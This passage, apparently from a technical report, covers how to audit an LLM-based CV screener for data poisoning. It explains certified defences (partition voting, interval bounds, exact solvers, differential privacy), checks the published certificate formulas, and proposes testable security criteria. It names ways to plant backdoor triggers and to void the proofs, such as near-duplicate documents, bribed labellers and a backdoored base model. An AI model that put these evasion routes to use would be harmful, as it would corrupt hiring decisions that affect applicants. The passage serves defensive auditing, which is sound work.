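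A pass on a small model is therefore weak evidence that a large one would pass. The developer should test at least three model sizes with the same number of planted documents, and treat an attack success rate that rises with size as a warning even if every model passes. If a small model fails, the developer has reason to fix the pipeline before paying for the full run.

The screener's developer can test its own fine-tuning at full size, without a stand-in. It can't repeat the downloaded model's pre-training, but it can ask the publisher whether anyone ran such a test and, if so, what size of model they used, how many documents they planted, and how many times they ran it.

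## Defences with a proof: splitting the data and voting

A certified defence is a training method with a proof that a bounded amount of poisoning can't change a stated result. The auditor doesn't have to guess what an attacker would try, as it does when testing with planted poison, but the developer has to build the model in a particular way. The best-developed approach splits the training data among many separate models and takes a majority vote. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead gives proofs for unmodified training of small models.

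### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate applies to one prediction. For a particular CV, it might guarantee that the screener would still output "reject" if up to 40 training documents had been different. The certified radius is then 40, the largest amount of poisoning that the proof covers. Another CV may have a radius of 3 or zero.

The answer can still be wrong. A screener that rejected everybody would have an unlimited radius on every CV but would be useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model gets right with a radius at least as large as a given attack.

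The guarantee also holds if the training data is already poisoned, because the proof covers any two datasets that differ by no more than the radius. If the developer unknowingly trained on 30 planted documents and a CV has a radius of 40, the screener would have made the same decision on that CV without those documents. An auditor can therefore compute the radius from the trained models, whether or not anyone has tampered with their data.

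Certified accuracy on ordinary test CVs, like plain accuracy, gives no assurance about CVs with a trigger phrase. However, the developer can compute a radius for every CV as it arrives. If 250 or fewer planted documents changed a decision, the proof implies that the changed decision has a radius below 250, so the employer can send every CV with a radius below that to a person. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on a model trained without poison. If the screener had already learned from clean training data to favour "rowing club", its certified decisions would have the same fault.

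### One document, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the basic method. The developer uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of k subsets, then trains one model on each subset. To classify an input, the developer runs all k models and takes the most common answer.

An example's hash depends only on its own content, so adding a document can't move any other document to a different subset. One inserted or deleted document therefore changes one subset, one model and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, and the lead shrinks by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certified radius is:

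r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up. Levine and Feizi break ties using a fixed order of the classes.

Suppose a version of the screener uses 250 models to sort CVs by department. For one CV, 140 models vote for "accounting", 60 for "sales" and 50 for other departments, so "accounting" leads by 80. Switching 40 votes from "accounting" to "sales" would tie them at 100 each, so the radius is 40 if ties go to "accounting" and 39 if they don't.

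Editing a document counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the edited text may have a new hash and be assigned to a different subset. Guaranteeing protection against an attacker who can edit 20 pages therefore requires a radius of 40.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of the theorem. An item's subset may depend on the item itself and on data known to be clean, but not on anything else an attacker could change. The auditor multiplies the number of changed items by the number of subsets each can affect, and compares the result with half the lead.

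This lets the developer choose what counts as an item. If the developer hashed each page's domain name instead of its text, every page from one site would go to the same model, and an attacker who filled a site with 500 fake profiles would change only one vote. But a few large profile sites may supply most of the screener's documents, which would leave most of the models with little training data.

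### What surviving 250 documents would take

To survive 250 inserted documents, the screener needs a lead of 500 votes, or 501 if ties go against the winner. That requires about 500 models that all agree, each trained on about 2,000 of the million documents. To survive the 500 documents in its threat model, the screener would need about 1,000 models that all agree, each trained on about 1,000 documents.

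Models rarely agree completely. If 80% of them give the same answer on a CV, the lead is 60% of the models, and a radius of 250 requires about 830 models, each trained on 1,200 documents. But models trained on less data make more mistakes and disagree more, which reduces the lead further.

In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, splitting the 50,000 training images into 50 subsets gave 70% accuracy without poisoning and a median radius of 9. With 250 subsets, accuracy fell to 56% and the median radius to 5. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 digit images, 1,200 subsets gave 96% accuracy and a median radius of 448.

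Splitting the data works worst when examples are scarce. Gosch and colleagues divided the labels of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven categories, into 281 subsets, which left about four labelled papers in each. Even with 80 subsets, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with 79% for one model trained on everything. To compensate, they let each model generate extra labels and links from the data it has.

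The screener would have the same problem with rare professions. If its million documents included 200 actuaries' CVs and were split into 500 subsets, about two thirds of the subsets would contain none. Most models would judge actuaries by what they had learned from other people's documents. The vote on an actuary's CV could therefore be close and its radius small, so the defence would protect unusual applicants least.

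According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), much of this trade-off may be unavoidable. It conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to answer accurately, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible.

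The defence adds computing time mainly when the models are used. Each document goes to only one model, so training all 500 takes about as long as training a single screener, 125 hours on an A100 chip. Running all 500 takes 500 times as long as running one. One model takes about 0.15 seconds to read a CV on that chip, so 500 take 75 seconds, and 10,000 CVs a month would take about 210 hours. An employer can wait overnight for a shortlist, but few people would wait over a minute for each chatbot reply.

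### Refinements and their published figures

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the subsets overlap. With 50 subsets and a spreading factor of 16, they cut the data into 800 small parts and train 800 models on 16 parts each. Every model still sees a fiftieth of the data, and one planted example can still affect a fiftieth of the votes. The guarantee improves because the auditor knows which 16 models used each part and can add up the damage from the worst parts, instead of assuming that every affected vote moves from winner to runner-up. Models that already voted for the runner-up, for example, cannot narrow the gap any further.

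*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. In the department example, the 50 models that chose neither "accounting" nor "sales" would now vote for whichever of the two they scored higher. If they split 30 to 20 in the leader's favour, the lead grows from 80 to 90 votes. An attacker could also eliminate the winner in the first round or get a third class into the run-off, so the certificate uses a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples the easiest attack would need. A run-off would change nothing for the original screener, which has only two answers.

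The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. These are historical figures for small image classifiers. An attack's size is the number of training images inserted or deleted. All the refinements train 16 times as many models as plain voting.

| Dataset and subsets | Attack size | Plain voting | Finite aggregation | Finite aggregation with run-off | 16 models per subset with run-off |
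|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 200 | 86.5% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 400 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 48.9% | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 22.1% | 27.5% |
| GTSRB, 50 | 10 | 74.2% | 74.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% |

Rezaei and colleagues report 61.5% for the last method on CIFAR-10 at an attack size of 10 with 32 models per subset, nearly nine points more than with 16. The same doubling added only 0.1 points on GTSRB. The gain differs so much between the two datasets that somebody should reproduce it before anyone relies on it.

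Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed subset. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jia, Cao and Gong trained 1,000 models on 100 randomly drawn MNIST images each. If 100 of the 60,000 images are poisoned, a sample has about an 85% chance of containing none of them, so most votes are unaffected. Certified accuracy was 91.1% against an attacker who modifies, deletes or inserts 100 images.

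Jia and colleagues count a modified image as one change, whereas Levine and Feizi count it as two. The comparable figure for plain voting is therefore 86.5% if the attacker alters 100 existing images, and 92.1% if the attacker only adds 100 images. Bagging's certificates also depend on estimated probabilities, and Jia and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the whole test set is wrong. Wang and colleagues object that this risk accumulates in a service that keeps receiving new inputs.

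All these figures assume that the attacker can spend the full budget on each test input separately. Wang and colleagues give the example of two inputs where an attacker could change either answer but not both. Certified accuracy is then 0%, although one answer is certain to stay unchanged. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead computes how many answers one attack could change at once. This "collective" certificate suits a requirement such as the one invented for the screener, under which 500 documents may change no more than 1% of decisions on the test CVs.

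Much larger radii are possible if an attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi let every model learn general features from all the images and split only the labels. With 1,000 subsets on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89% and the median radius was 392 changed labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one changed label is enough to change a model's vote. They calculate how many changes each model's vote would take, then find the fewest that would overturn the overall vote. On CIFAR-10, the median radius with 10 subsets was up to 26.5% larger than with 1,000 subsets under the old assumption. Their main results are for an idealised network of infinite width. For the screener, label certificates would cover labels changed by a bribed contract worker but not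 planted web pages.

### Certifying generated text

In generated text, each token affects the ones after it, so a certificate for the tenth token guarantees nothing if an attacker can change the third. There are also far too many possible replies to treat each as a class. Ghitu and Wicker address these problems by defining two properties.

*Stability* means an attacker who changes up to k training examples can't change the output at all. It suits text in which every detail matters, such as the quantity of a chemical in a laboratory procedure. *Validity* means the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output. For example, a cleaning guide may begin in many acceptable ways, as long as it never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

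Suppose ten models vote on the next token, with five votes for A, four for B and one for C. Changing a single vote can make B win, so the output isn't stable. But if C is the harmful token, the attacker has to move three votes to make it win, two from A and one from B. Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, counts these moves. It moves votes to the harmful token from the leader until the leader is level with the second-placed token, then from both, and so on until the harmful token wins.

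For longer text, the models vote on each token in turn, and the certificate uses the smallest radius from those votes. In a faster version, each model writes a phrase of, for example, five tokens before each vote. The votes may then spread over many slightly different phrases, which weakens the certificate. A validity certificate covers only the harmful wording that somebody has listed, so a paraphrase needs its own certificate.

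In the larger test, an AI agent chose among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 subsets of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. They treated every valid tool call except the chosen one as harmful. The median radius was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. They report no comparison with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. On a single chip, a reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers of each model made replies about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

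The other tests used Anthropic's data on which of two replies people preferred. Ghitu and Wicker split this data into 20 subsets for each of three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With 20 voters, the radius cannot exceed 10 examples, however large the dataset is.

| Certified property | 1 changed example | 9 changed examples |
|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same, plain voting | 86–95% of prompts | 10–46% |
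| First token stays the same, run-off | 100% | 42–62% |
| Average length that stays the same, run-off | 8 tokens | about 1 token |
| Attacker can't produce the first harmful token | 100% | 26–55% |
| Average length before the harmful text can appear | 20–25 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

The practical attacks mentioned earlier poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than any radius in the table. The proof does not cover attacks that large, so the fall in their success rate was observed in tests but is not guaranteed.

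### Checking the language certificates

The stability results for plain voting follow from Levine and Feizi's theorem, applied to each token. The validity results need checking because the paper's formula appears to return the harmful output's final number of votes instead of the number the attacker must move. If 500 models split 300 to 200 against the harmful output, moving 51 votes puts it ahead. The formula gives 250 because it includes the 200 votes the harmful output already had. The two counts agree when the harmful output starts with no votes, so the median of 249 may well be right, but an auditor needs the raw votes to confirm it.

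The paper's guarantee of safety also differs between the main text, where it covers budgets below the radius, and the appendix, where it covers budgets up to and including the radius. Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the size of the smallest attack that succeeds, so only the main text's version can be correct.

The most impressive figures come from a collective version for several prompts. With nine changed examples, it certifies that the attacker can't produce the first harmful token on 93–99% of prompts. According to the proof, the attacker gains nothing more from models that already vote for the harmful output. In the printed optimisation, this is reversed, and the attacker can use only those models. The optimisation also maximises the share of prompts that the attacker changes, but in the theorem the result is used as the share that stays safe. These could be printing errors that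 never affected the experiments, but an auditor should see the code before accepting the figures.

### What an auditor would recompute

For a screener built from 500 voting models, the auditor could work as follows:

1. It recomputes every document's hash and confirms that each document is in the right subset and no other.
2. It retrains a random sample of the models from their subsets, with the recorded settings and random seeds, and compares their votes with those of the developer's models.
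3. It runs all 500 models on the test CVs, counts the votes and applies the formula with the stated tie rule.
4. It reports accuracy without poisoning next to certified accuracy at the size of attack in the threat model.

Retraining one model takes about 15 minutes on an A100, so retraining 60 takes about 15 hours. If all 60 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the models, or 25, are false. Each false model could give an attacker one vote, so a cautious auditor would subtract 25 from every radius.

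The proof also assumes that training on the same subset always gives the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed. If re-runs without tampering sometimes produce different votes, the auditor can count the models whose votes vary as already compromised. Language models that choose tokens at random also need fixed random numbers when they reply.

### What voids the proof

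The simplest way to defeat the certificate is to plant more documents than the radius covers. Exact copies don't help the attacker because they share a hash and land in the same subset, but changing one letter in each copy scatters them across subsets. Ten thousand near-copies would probably reach all 500 models, and the certificate wouldn't cover them. A contract worker who labels 10,000 documents could also corrupt every subset, so the threat model has to count the documents bribed workers handle rather than the number of workers bribed.

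Any step that uses the whole dataset can also let one document affect more than one vote. Levine and Feizi found that code they had borrowed scaled images using averages from the entire training set, so one planted image could slightly affect every model. They fixed this by computing the averages within each subset. The screener's filters carry the same risk. If a filter removes near-duplicates from the full million documents, a planted CV could cause it to delete a genuine one from another subset. A planted CV could also shift an outlier filter's threshold for every subset. The developer should run such filters inside each subset, or prove how many subsets one document can affect.

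A developer may want to save running costs by training one small model to imitate the vote, but the vote's certificate doesn't automatically apply to that model.

The most serious gap for the screener is the downloaded language model. Jia and colleagues explicitly assume that their pre-trained model is unpoisoned, and Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. If all 500 voters start from the same backdoored model and the backdoor survives fine-tuning, all 500 may shortlist a CV that contains the trigger. The attacker would then control the decision, even though the vote would be unanimous and the radius would be 250, the highest possible.

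Using several starting models would limit the damage. If 50 voters were built on each of ten models from different publishers, one poisoned starting model could change 50 of the 500 votes. A unanimous decision would survive those changed votes plus 200 planted documents. However, the publishers may have trained on many of the same web pages, in which case one attacker could have poisoned several of the ten models.

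## Defences with a proof: bounding the effect on training

Voting requires the employer to run hundreds of models for every CV. Other certified defences keep a single model and calculate how much a limited number of poisoned documents could have changed it. They all assume that training starts from a clean model, so none of them covers a backdoor in the downloaded language model.

### Keeping every parameter between two limits

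In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues compute lower and upper limits for every parameter after each training step. No attack within the stated budget could have pushed a parameter outside its limits.

Training processes the examples in batches. Each example in a batch has a gradient, with one number per parameter showing how the example would shift it. The program averages the gradients, multiplies the average by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. One planted document could have an enormous gradient, so the developer also clips the gradients by reducing any number above a chosen limit to that limit, and does the same for large negative numbers.

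A toy model has one parameter, w, and predicts the number w for every example. Each example's gradient is w minus its label. In this example, w starts at 0.5, the five labels are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the learning rate is 0.1 and the clipping limit is 1. The gradients are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their average is 0.3. One step of clean training moves w to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.47.

Now let an attacker replace one of the five examples:

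- To push w down as far as possible, the attacker replaces the example with gradient 0.1 by one with gradient 1. The average becomes 0.48 and w falls to 0.452.
- To push w up as far as possible, the attacker replaces the example with gradient 0.5 by one with gradient −1. The average becomes 0 and w stays at 0.5.

After one step, w must therefore lie between 0.452 and 0.5.

In the second step, the program doesn't know where w lies between those limits, so every gradient becomes an interval too. The largest possible average is 0.48 and the smallest is −0.0384. To be safe, the program subtracts the largest change from the lower limit and the smallest from the upper limit:

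new lower limit = 0.452 − 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.404

new upper limit = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−0.0384) = 0.504

The interval has widened from 0.048 to 0.100. No real attack could reach either end. The new lower limit, for example, combines a w of 0.452 with an average of 0.48, which requires w to be 0.5. The true range is 0.408 to 0.500. After ten steps, the interval is 0.70 wide and the true range is 0.34 wide. With more training, the interval would keep widening, but the true range would never be wider than 0.6.

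With more parameters, the bound becomes looser still, because the program picks the worst documents separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same documents for all of them. The program also allows the full budget in every batch. If the screener's developer trained on a million documents in 100 batches of 10,000, a budget of 500 would allow for 50,000 poisoned documents over the run, yet the certificate would cover only 500. Sosnin and colleagues suggest a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for attackers who can't influence the order of the data. If the 500 documents fall into batches at random, the chance that any batch gets more than 15 is under 1%, so the developer could calculate with 15 per batch and accept that risk.

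After training, the auditor runs a CV through the model with intervals in place of parameters, which gives an interval for each answer's score. If the lowest possible score for "reject" is above the highest possible score for "shortlist", the "reject" decision is certified. To cover a backdoor, the auditor also lets the input vary within an interval. This works better for a faint pattern on an image than for a four-word phrase in a CV.

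The proof assumes that poisoning changes neither the starting parameters nor the order of the remaining examples. The developer therefore can't combine this certificate, as it stands, with the check that computes the order from the documents' hashes.

### Exact answers for very small models

The bound has no slack if a solver treats the whole training run as one problem. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Sosnin and colleagues write every training step as equations, add a yes-or-no variable for whether each example is poisoned, and have the solver find the attack that does the most damage. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

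The solver tracks the damage from the worst attack found so far and a proven ceiling on the damage from any attack. It splits the problem into cases, such as "example 17 is poisoned" and "example 17 is clean", and discards a case once its ceiling is no higher than the damage from an attack already found. When the overall ceiling equals the damage from the worst attack found, the solver has the exact worst case. An auditor could then get a definite yes or no to a question such as "Can five flipped labels cause more than ten errors on these 40 test points?" A "yes" comes with the attack, which the auditor can confirm by retraining. If the solver runs out of time, its ceiling is still a valid certificate, though it may be higher than the true worst case.

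*Abstract Gradient Training* compares the interval and exact methods on a model with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps on 128 points with one flipped label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals whose widths added up to 340. The exact method took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.

The table lists the main poisoning experiments from both papers.

| Method and model | Training data | Attack | Result |
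|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 2 million household electricity readings | Slight changes to as many as 10,000 readings per batch of 10,000 | The ceiling on the error was still informative |
| Intervals, linear classifier | 60,000 MNIST digits | Flipped labels | Certificates in seconds, but weaker than voting's |
| Intervals, final layer of a small image network | Retinal scans, in batches of 6,000 | Flipped labels | It took 600 per batch to cancel the certified benefit of fine-tuning |
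| Intervals, final layers of a steering network | Driving video | Slight changes to steering labels | The ceiling on the error rose with the number of changed labels |
| Exact, linear classifier | 80 iris flowers | 8 replaced examples | Better problem formulations shortened the search |
| Exact, linear regression | 320 diabetes patients | 50 altered labels | The worst attack kept training from settling |
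| Exact, linear classifier | 100 artificial points | Flipped labels | Exact for up to 5 flips |

Computing intervals typically added less than a twofold overhead to training. The exact experiments were limited to one hour on eight processor threads. In them, the interval methods certified an accuracy of 0%, because the datasets were so small that a few poisoned examples made up a large share of the data.

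The interval results come from unusually short training. The MNIST classifier was trained for three steps, each using all 60,000 images. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data, and that guarantees are weaker for larger networks. The retinal experiment also shows that it is hard to guarantee protection against backdoors. Letting an attacker change each pixel value by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy on the altered images to below 50%, even without any poisoning.

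Neither method comes close to certifying full fine-tuning of the screener. The exact method needs a copy of every parameter for every step. With 7.5 billion parameters and 1,000 steps, that is 7.5 trillion variables. A more realistic design would freeze the language model and train a small classifier on its output. Sosnin and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and 40,000 film reviews, training only a network with one layer of 100 neurons. But they used the resulting intervals to protect reviewers' privacy, and they report no certified accuracy against poisoning for that model.

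### Why exact answers are hard to compute

The difficulty exists even for a simple attack on a simple model, and faster computers won't remove it. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and answer according to the sign of the total. The attacker can only flip labels and wants a particular answer for one chosen input. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the attacker's answer.

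Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set of flips, but no known method quickly finds the smallest set in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, which is to find the smallest set of towns on a map such that every road between two towns has at least one end in the set. Gupta and colleagues turn the map into a training set with one example for each town and one for each road, built so that the smallest number of flips equals the smallest number of towns. A fast way to measure robustness would therefore give a fast way to solve the town problem and every other NP-complete problem.

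The result concerns the hardest cases, so many real datasets may be easier. It also doesn't rule out fast methods that give a range instead of an exact number, such as RobustRange, which Gupta and colleagues built. For the lower bound, RobustRange splits the data into small pieces, solves each piece exactly and adds up the answers. This is valid because any set of flips that works for the whole dataset must also work within each piece. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label, trains a classifier, and counts how many original labels the classifier gets wrong, since flipping those labels is one way to meet the definition.

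The experiments covered 15 datasets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training examples. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the labels, for handwritten digits, to about 31%, for loan applications. For one image of a "0", changing two training labels was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify it as a "4". The lower bounds were much less informative, averaging below one label on 11 of the 15 datasets. On census data, the median lower bound was zero, although 5% of the test inputs had a lower bound above 500. Each lower bound took under four minutes to compute on average, and each upper bound took under two.

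A developer shouldn't report these lower bounds as certified radii. They assume that a linear classifier fits every label after the flips, but real training usually leaves some examples misclassified, so fewer flips might be enough to change the answer. On noisy data, much of the bound may come from labels that no linear classifier would have fitted anyway.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

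Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training data. It limits how much one record can change the probability of any training result, which requires randomness in training. The best-known method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the gradients.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible trained models. Training is ε-differentially private if

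P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S).

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this to derive a limit on poisoning. An attacker's changes to k records can be treated as k single changes. Each multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most e^(kε).

| ε | 50 records | 250 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|
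| 0.001 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 12 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 10²¹⁷ |

S can be any set of models, such as the screeners that shortlist weak CVs containing "certified in lattice bookkeeping", so the limit covers backdoors with any trigger. Suppose clean training would produce such a screener in 0.1% of runs. With ε = 0.01, an attacker who plants 250 documents can raise that to at most 1.2%, and one who plants 500 to at most 15%. Setting ε = 1 can give each individual a reasonable privacy guarantee, but the calculated limit for 250 planted documents is then far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing against them.

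This limits the probability of a bad training run, but the employer receives only one screener, which could still come from a bad run. To certify a decision, the developer could train many screeners with fresh noise and use their most common answer. If it trains 300 and they all reject a CV, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of screeners trained this way would shortlist it. Changing 250 records could raise that share to at most about 12%, so most screeners would still reject the CV. But 300 training runs would take more than four years on one A100. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of argument to certify predictions when many devices train one model together.

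DP-SGD provides a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows an extra probability δ for each changed record. For k records, the limit becomes

P ≤ e^(kε) × P′ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1),

where P and P′ are the probabilities with and without the attack. For 250 records and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 1,100 times δ. A δ of one in a million adds only 0.1 percentage points, but one in ten thousand adds 11. An auditor therefore needs both numbers. The auditor should also ask whether replacing a page counts as one change or, as in plain voting, two.

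Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything except the random noise. A developer that records the noise seed so that an auditor can repeat the training must therefore keep the seed secret until nobody can change the data any more.

Ma and colleagues attacked two differentially private learning methods and succeeded once they could poison enough records, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. The methods may protect better than the bound guarantees, or a stronger attack may exist. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets tighter certificates by tracking the smallest valid δ for every ε instead of using a single (ε, δ) pair. It also adds noise to the inputs when the model is in use, so that one certificate covers both poisoned training data and a trigger that changes the input slightly.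 Its experiments use the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image sets.

A smaller ε requires more noise, and noise usually makes a model less accurate. *Abstract Gradient Training* also warns that private training can introduce discriminatory effects. A developer of hiring software would need to check for these effects before using the method, even if average accuracy stayed high.

### How the certified defences compare

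| Defence | Change to training | Attacks covered | Largest model shown | Cost | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Split the data and train many models | Any change to a limited number of examples | 500 voters of 1 billion parameters, or 20 of 4 billion (Ghitu and Wicker) | With 500 voters, 500 times the computing per answer | Large when examples are scarce, and not measured against a single model in the language tests |
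| Intervals | Fixed order and starting parameters, clipping for arbitrary replacements, usually few steps | A limited number of replaced, deleted or slightly altered examples, and small triggers | Final layers of a steering network | Typically less than a twofold overhead | No general figure, but clipping and short training can reduce accuracy |
| Exact solution | Fixed order and starting parameters | A limited number of replaced or altered examples | One linear layer | Up to an hour per problem, sometimes without an exact answer | None |
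| Differential privacy | Clipping and noise | Any change to a limited number of records, as a limit on probability | Image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Many training runs to certify a decision | Grows as ε shrinks |

Voting has the strongest evidence for language models. In the one direct comparison with intervals, on flipped MNIST labels, voting also certified more at every attack size, but it took 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while intervals took a few seconds. Ghitu and Wicker could train and deploy their 500 voters in under two hours on one graphics chip, and they say that running the voters in parallel would make replies as fast as a single model's. The employer would then need far more hardware to process the same number of CVs.

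For the screener's developer, voting is the most realistic way to certify resistance to 250 planted documents. The interval method is worth trying if the developer trains only a small classifier on top of a frozen model. The exact method is most useful for checking other certificates on toy problems, since a single real attack that exceeds a certificate's limit proves the certificate wrong.

### Common defences without a certificate

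The filters that developers use most have no such proof. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates a ceiling on the error of a model whose developer removes outliers before training. The ceiling is approximate because it assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to be close, and that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model. Models trained on two image datasets resisted poisoning well even with a simple filter. On film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data could raise the test error from 12% to 23%. The ceiling also applies only to average error, so it doesn't limit the model's error on the few CVs that contain a trigger.

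Several other defences also lack a certificate: removing duplicates, having a language model judge each document, scanning the finished model for triggers, and fine-tuning again on clean data. Earlier defences for language models, such as merging several models and training with special security tokens, are largely heuristic, according to Ghitu and Wicker.

DP-SGD belongs in this group when ε is too large for the number of records an attacker could change. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which DP-SGD reduced the effect of poisoning. Poisoned examples tended to have larger gradients that pointed in unusual directions, so clipping and noise weakened their influence. An attacker who keeps the gradients small and ordinary may do better, and the privacy proof doesn't rule that out with ε = 1 and 250 planted documents.

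## Turning a stated security goal into a criterion that can be tested

An auditor can plant poison in a copy of the training data or compute a certified radius, but neither test can be passed until someone decides what result is good enough. The AI Act leaves that decision largely to the provider. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which concerns the same kind of system as the CV screener, includes a compliance checklist where the provider has to state which thresholds indicate an appropriate level of cybersecurity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists translating governance goals into requirements as an unsolved problem.

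### From a goal to a criterion

"The system shall withstand data poisoning" is only a goal. *Lost in Vagueness* divides any claim of robustness into what must stay stable and what it must stay stable against. For the screener, the decision on a weak CV must stay "reject" even if an outsider has planted documents. A usable criterion needs several more details, and if one is missing, the developer and the auditor can disagree about whether the system meets it.

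| Element | Choice for the screener | Likely dispute if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who can publish web pages but can't change labels | Whether a bribed contract worker counts |
| Amount | Up to 500 documents of at most 5 KB each | Whether ten planted documents are a fair test |
| Behaviour to prevent | A phrase gets a rejected CV shortlisted | Whether a small drop in accuracy is a failure |
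| Measurement | Add the phrase to 1,000 rejected CVs and count the changed decisions | Whether ordinary test CVs are enough |
| Threshold | At most four changes in each of ten training runs | Whether five changes are acceptable |
| Evidence kept | The planted CVs, phrases, random seeds, test models and all results | Whether the developer left out failed runs |
| Who can repeat it | Any tester with access to the data, code and starting model | Whether the auditor must trust the developer's report |

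*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German assessment catalogue, starts with risks and objectives, sets criteria, and only then turns to protective measures. A developer that buys a filter before setting criteria may be tempted to write criteria the filter already meets.

The threshold needs the most care. Suppose the developer wants to show that the phrase works on fewer than 1% of rejected CVs. Allowing no changed decisions among 300 CVs would show this with 95% confidence, but it would also fail good screeners, because any added phrase can occasionally change the decision on a borderline CV. If that happens once in 1,000 CVs, ten test screeners with 300 CVs each have only a 5% chance of all passing. Testing each screener on 1,000 CVs and allowing up to four changed decisions gives at least as much confidence, and raises the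 chance that all ten pass to 96%.

### Three versions of the requirement

The weakest version, like the two that follow, is invented for the screener. It asks only for records:

> Before training, the developer shall record the address and collection time of every training document and enter the root hash of the documents in a public log. At the audit, the root hash of the stored documents shall match the logged hash, and a random sample of 300 records shall contain no errors.

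An auditor could certify that the stored documents existed on the day of the log entry and that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the records are wrong. An auditor who also repeated the training run could certify that these documents produced the screener. A screener trained on 500 planted CVs would still pass these checks, because none of them tests whether a document was planted.

The second version requires a planted-poison test:

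> For each of ten test screeners, an independent tester shall write 500 CVs containing a phrase unknown to the developer and mix them into a copy of the documents before filtering and labelling. The developer shall train each test screener with a new random seed. Adding the phrase to 1,000 rejected CVs shall change at most four of each test screener's decisions.

Here the auditor could certify that ten attempts at a described attack failed. That result is still compatible with the attack working in up to 26% of training runs, so a stricter criterion would need more runs. The auditor couldn't certify that a different attack would fail, or that the screener on sale has no backdoor.

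The third version requires a certificate:

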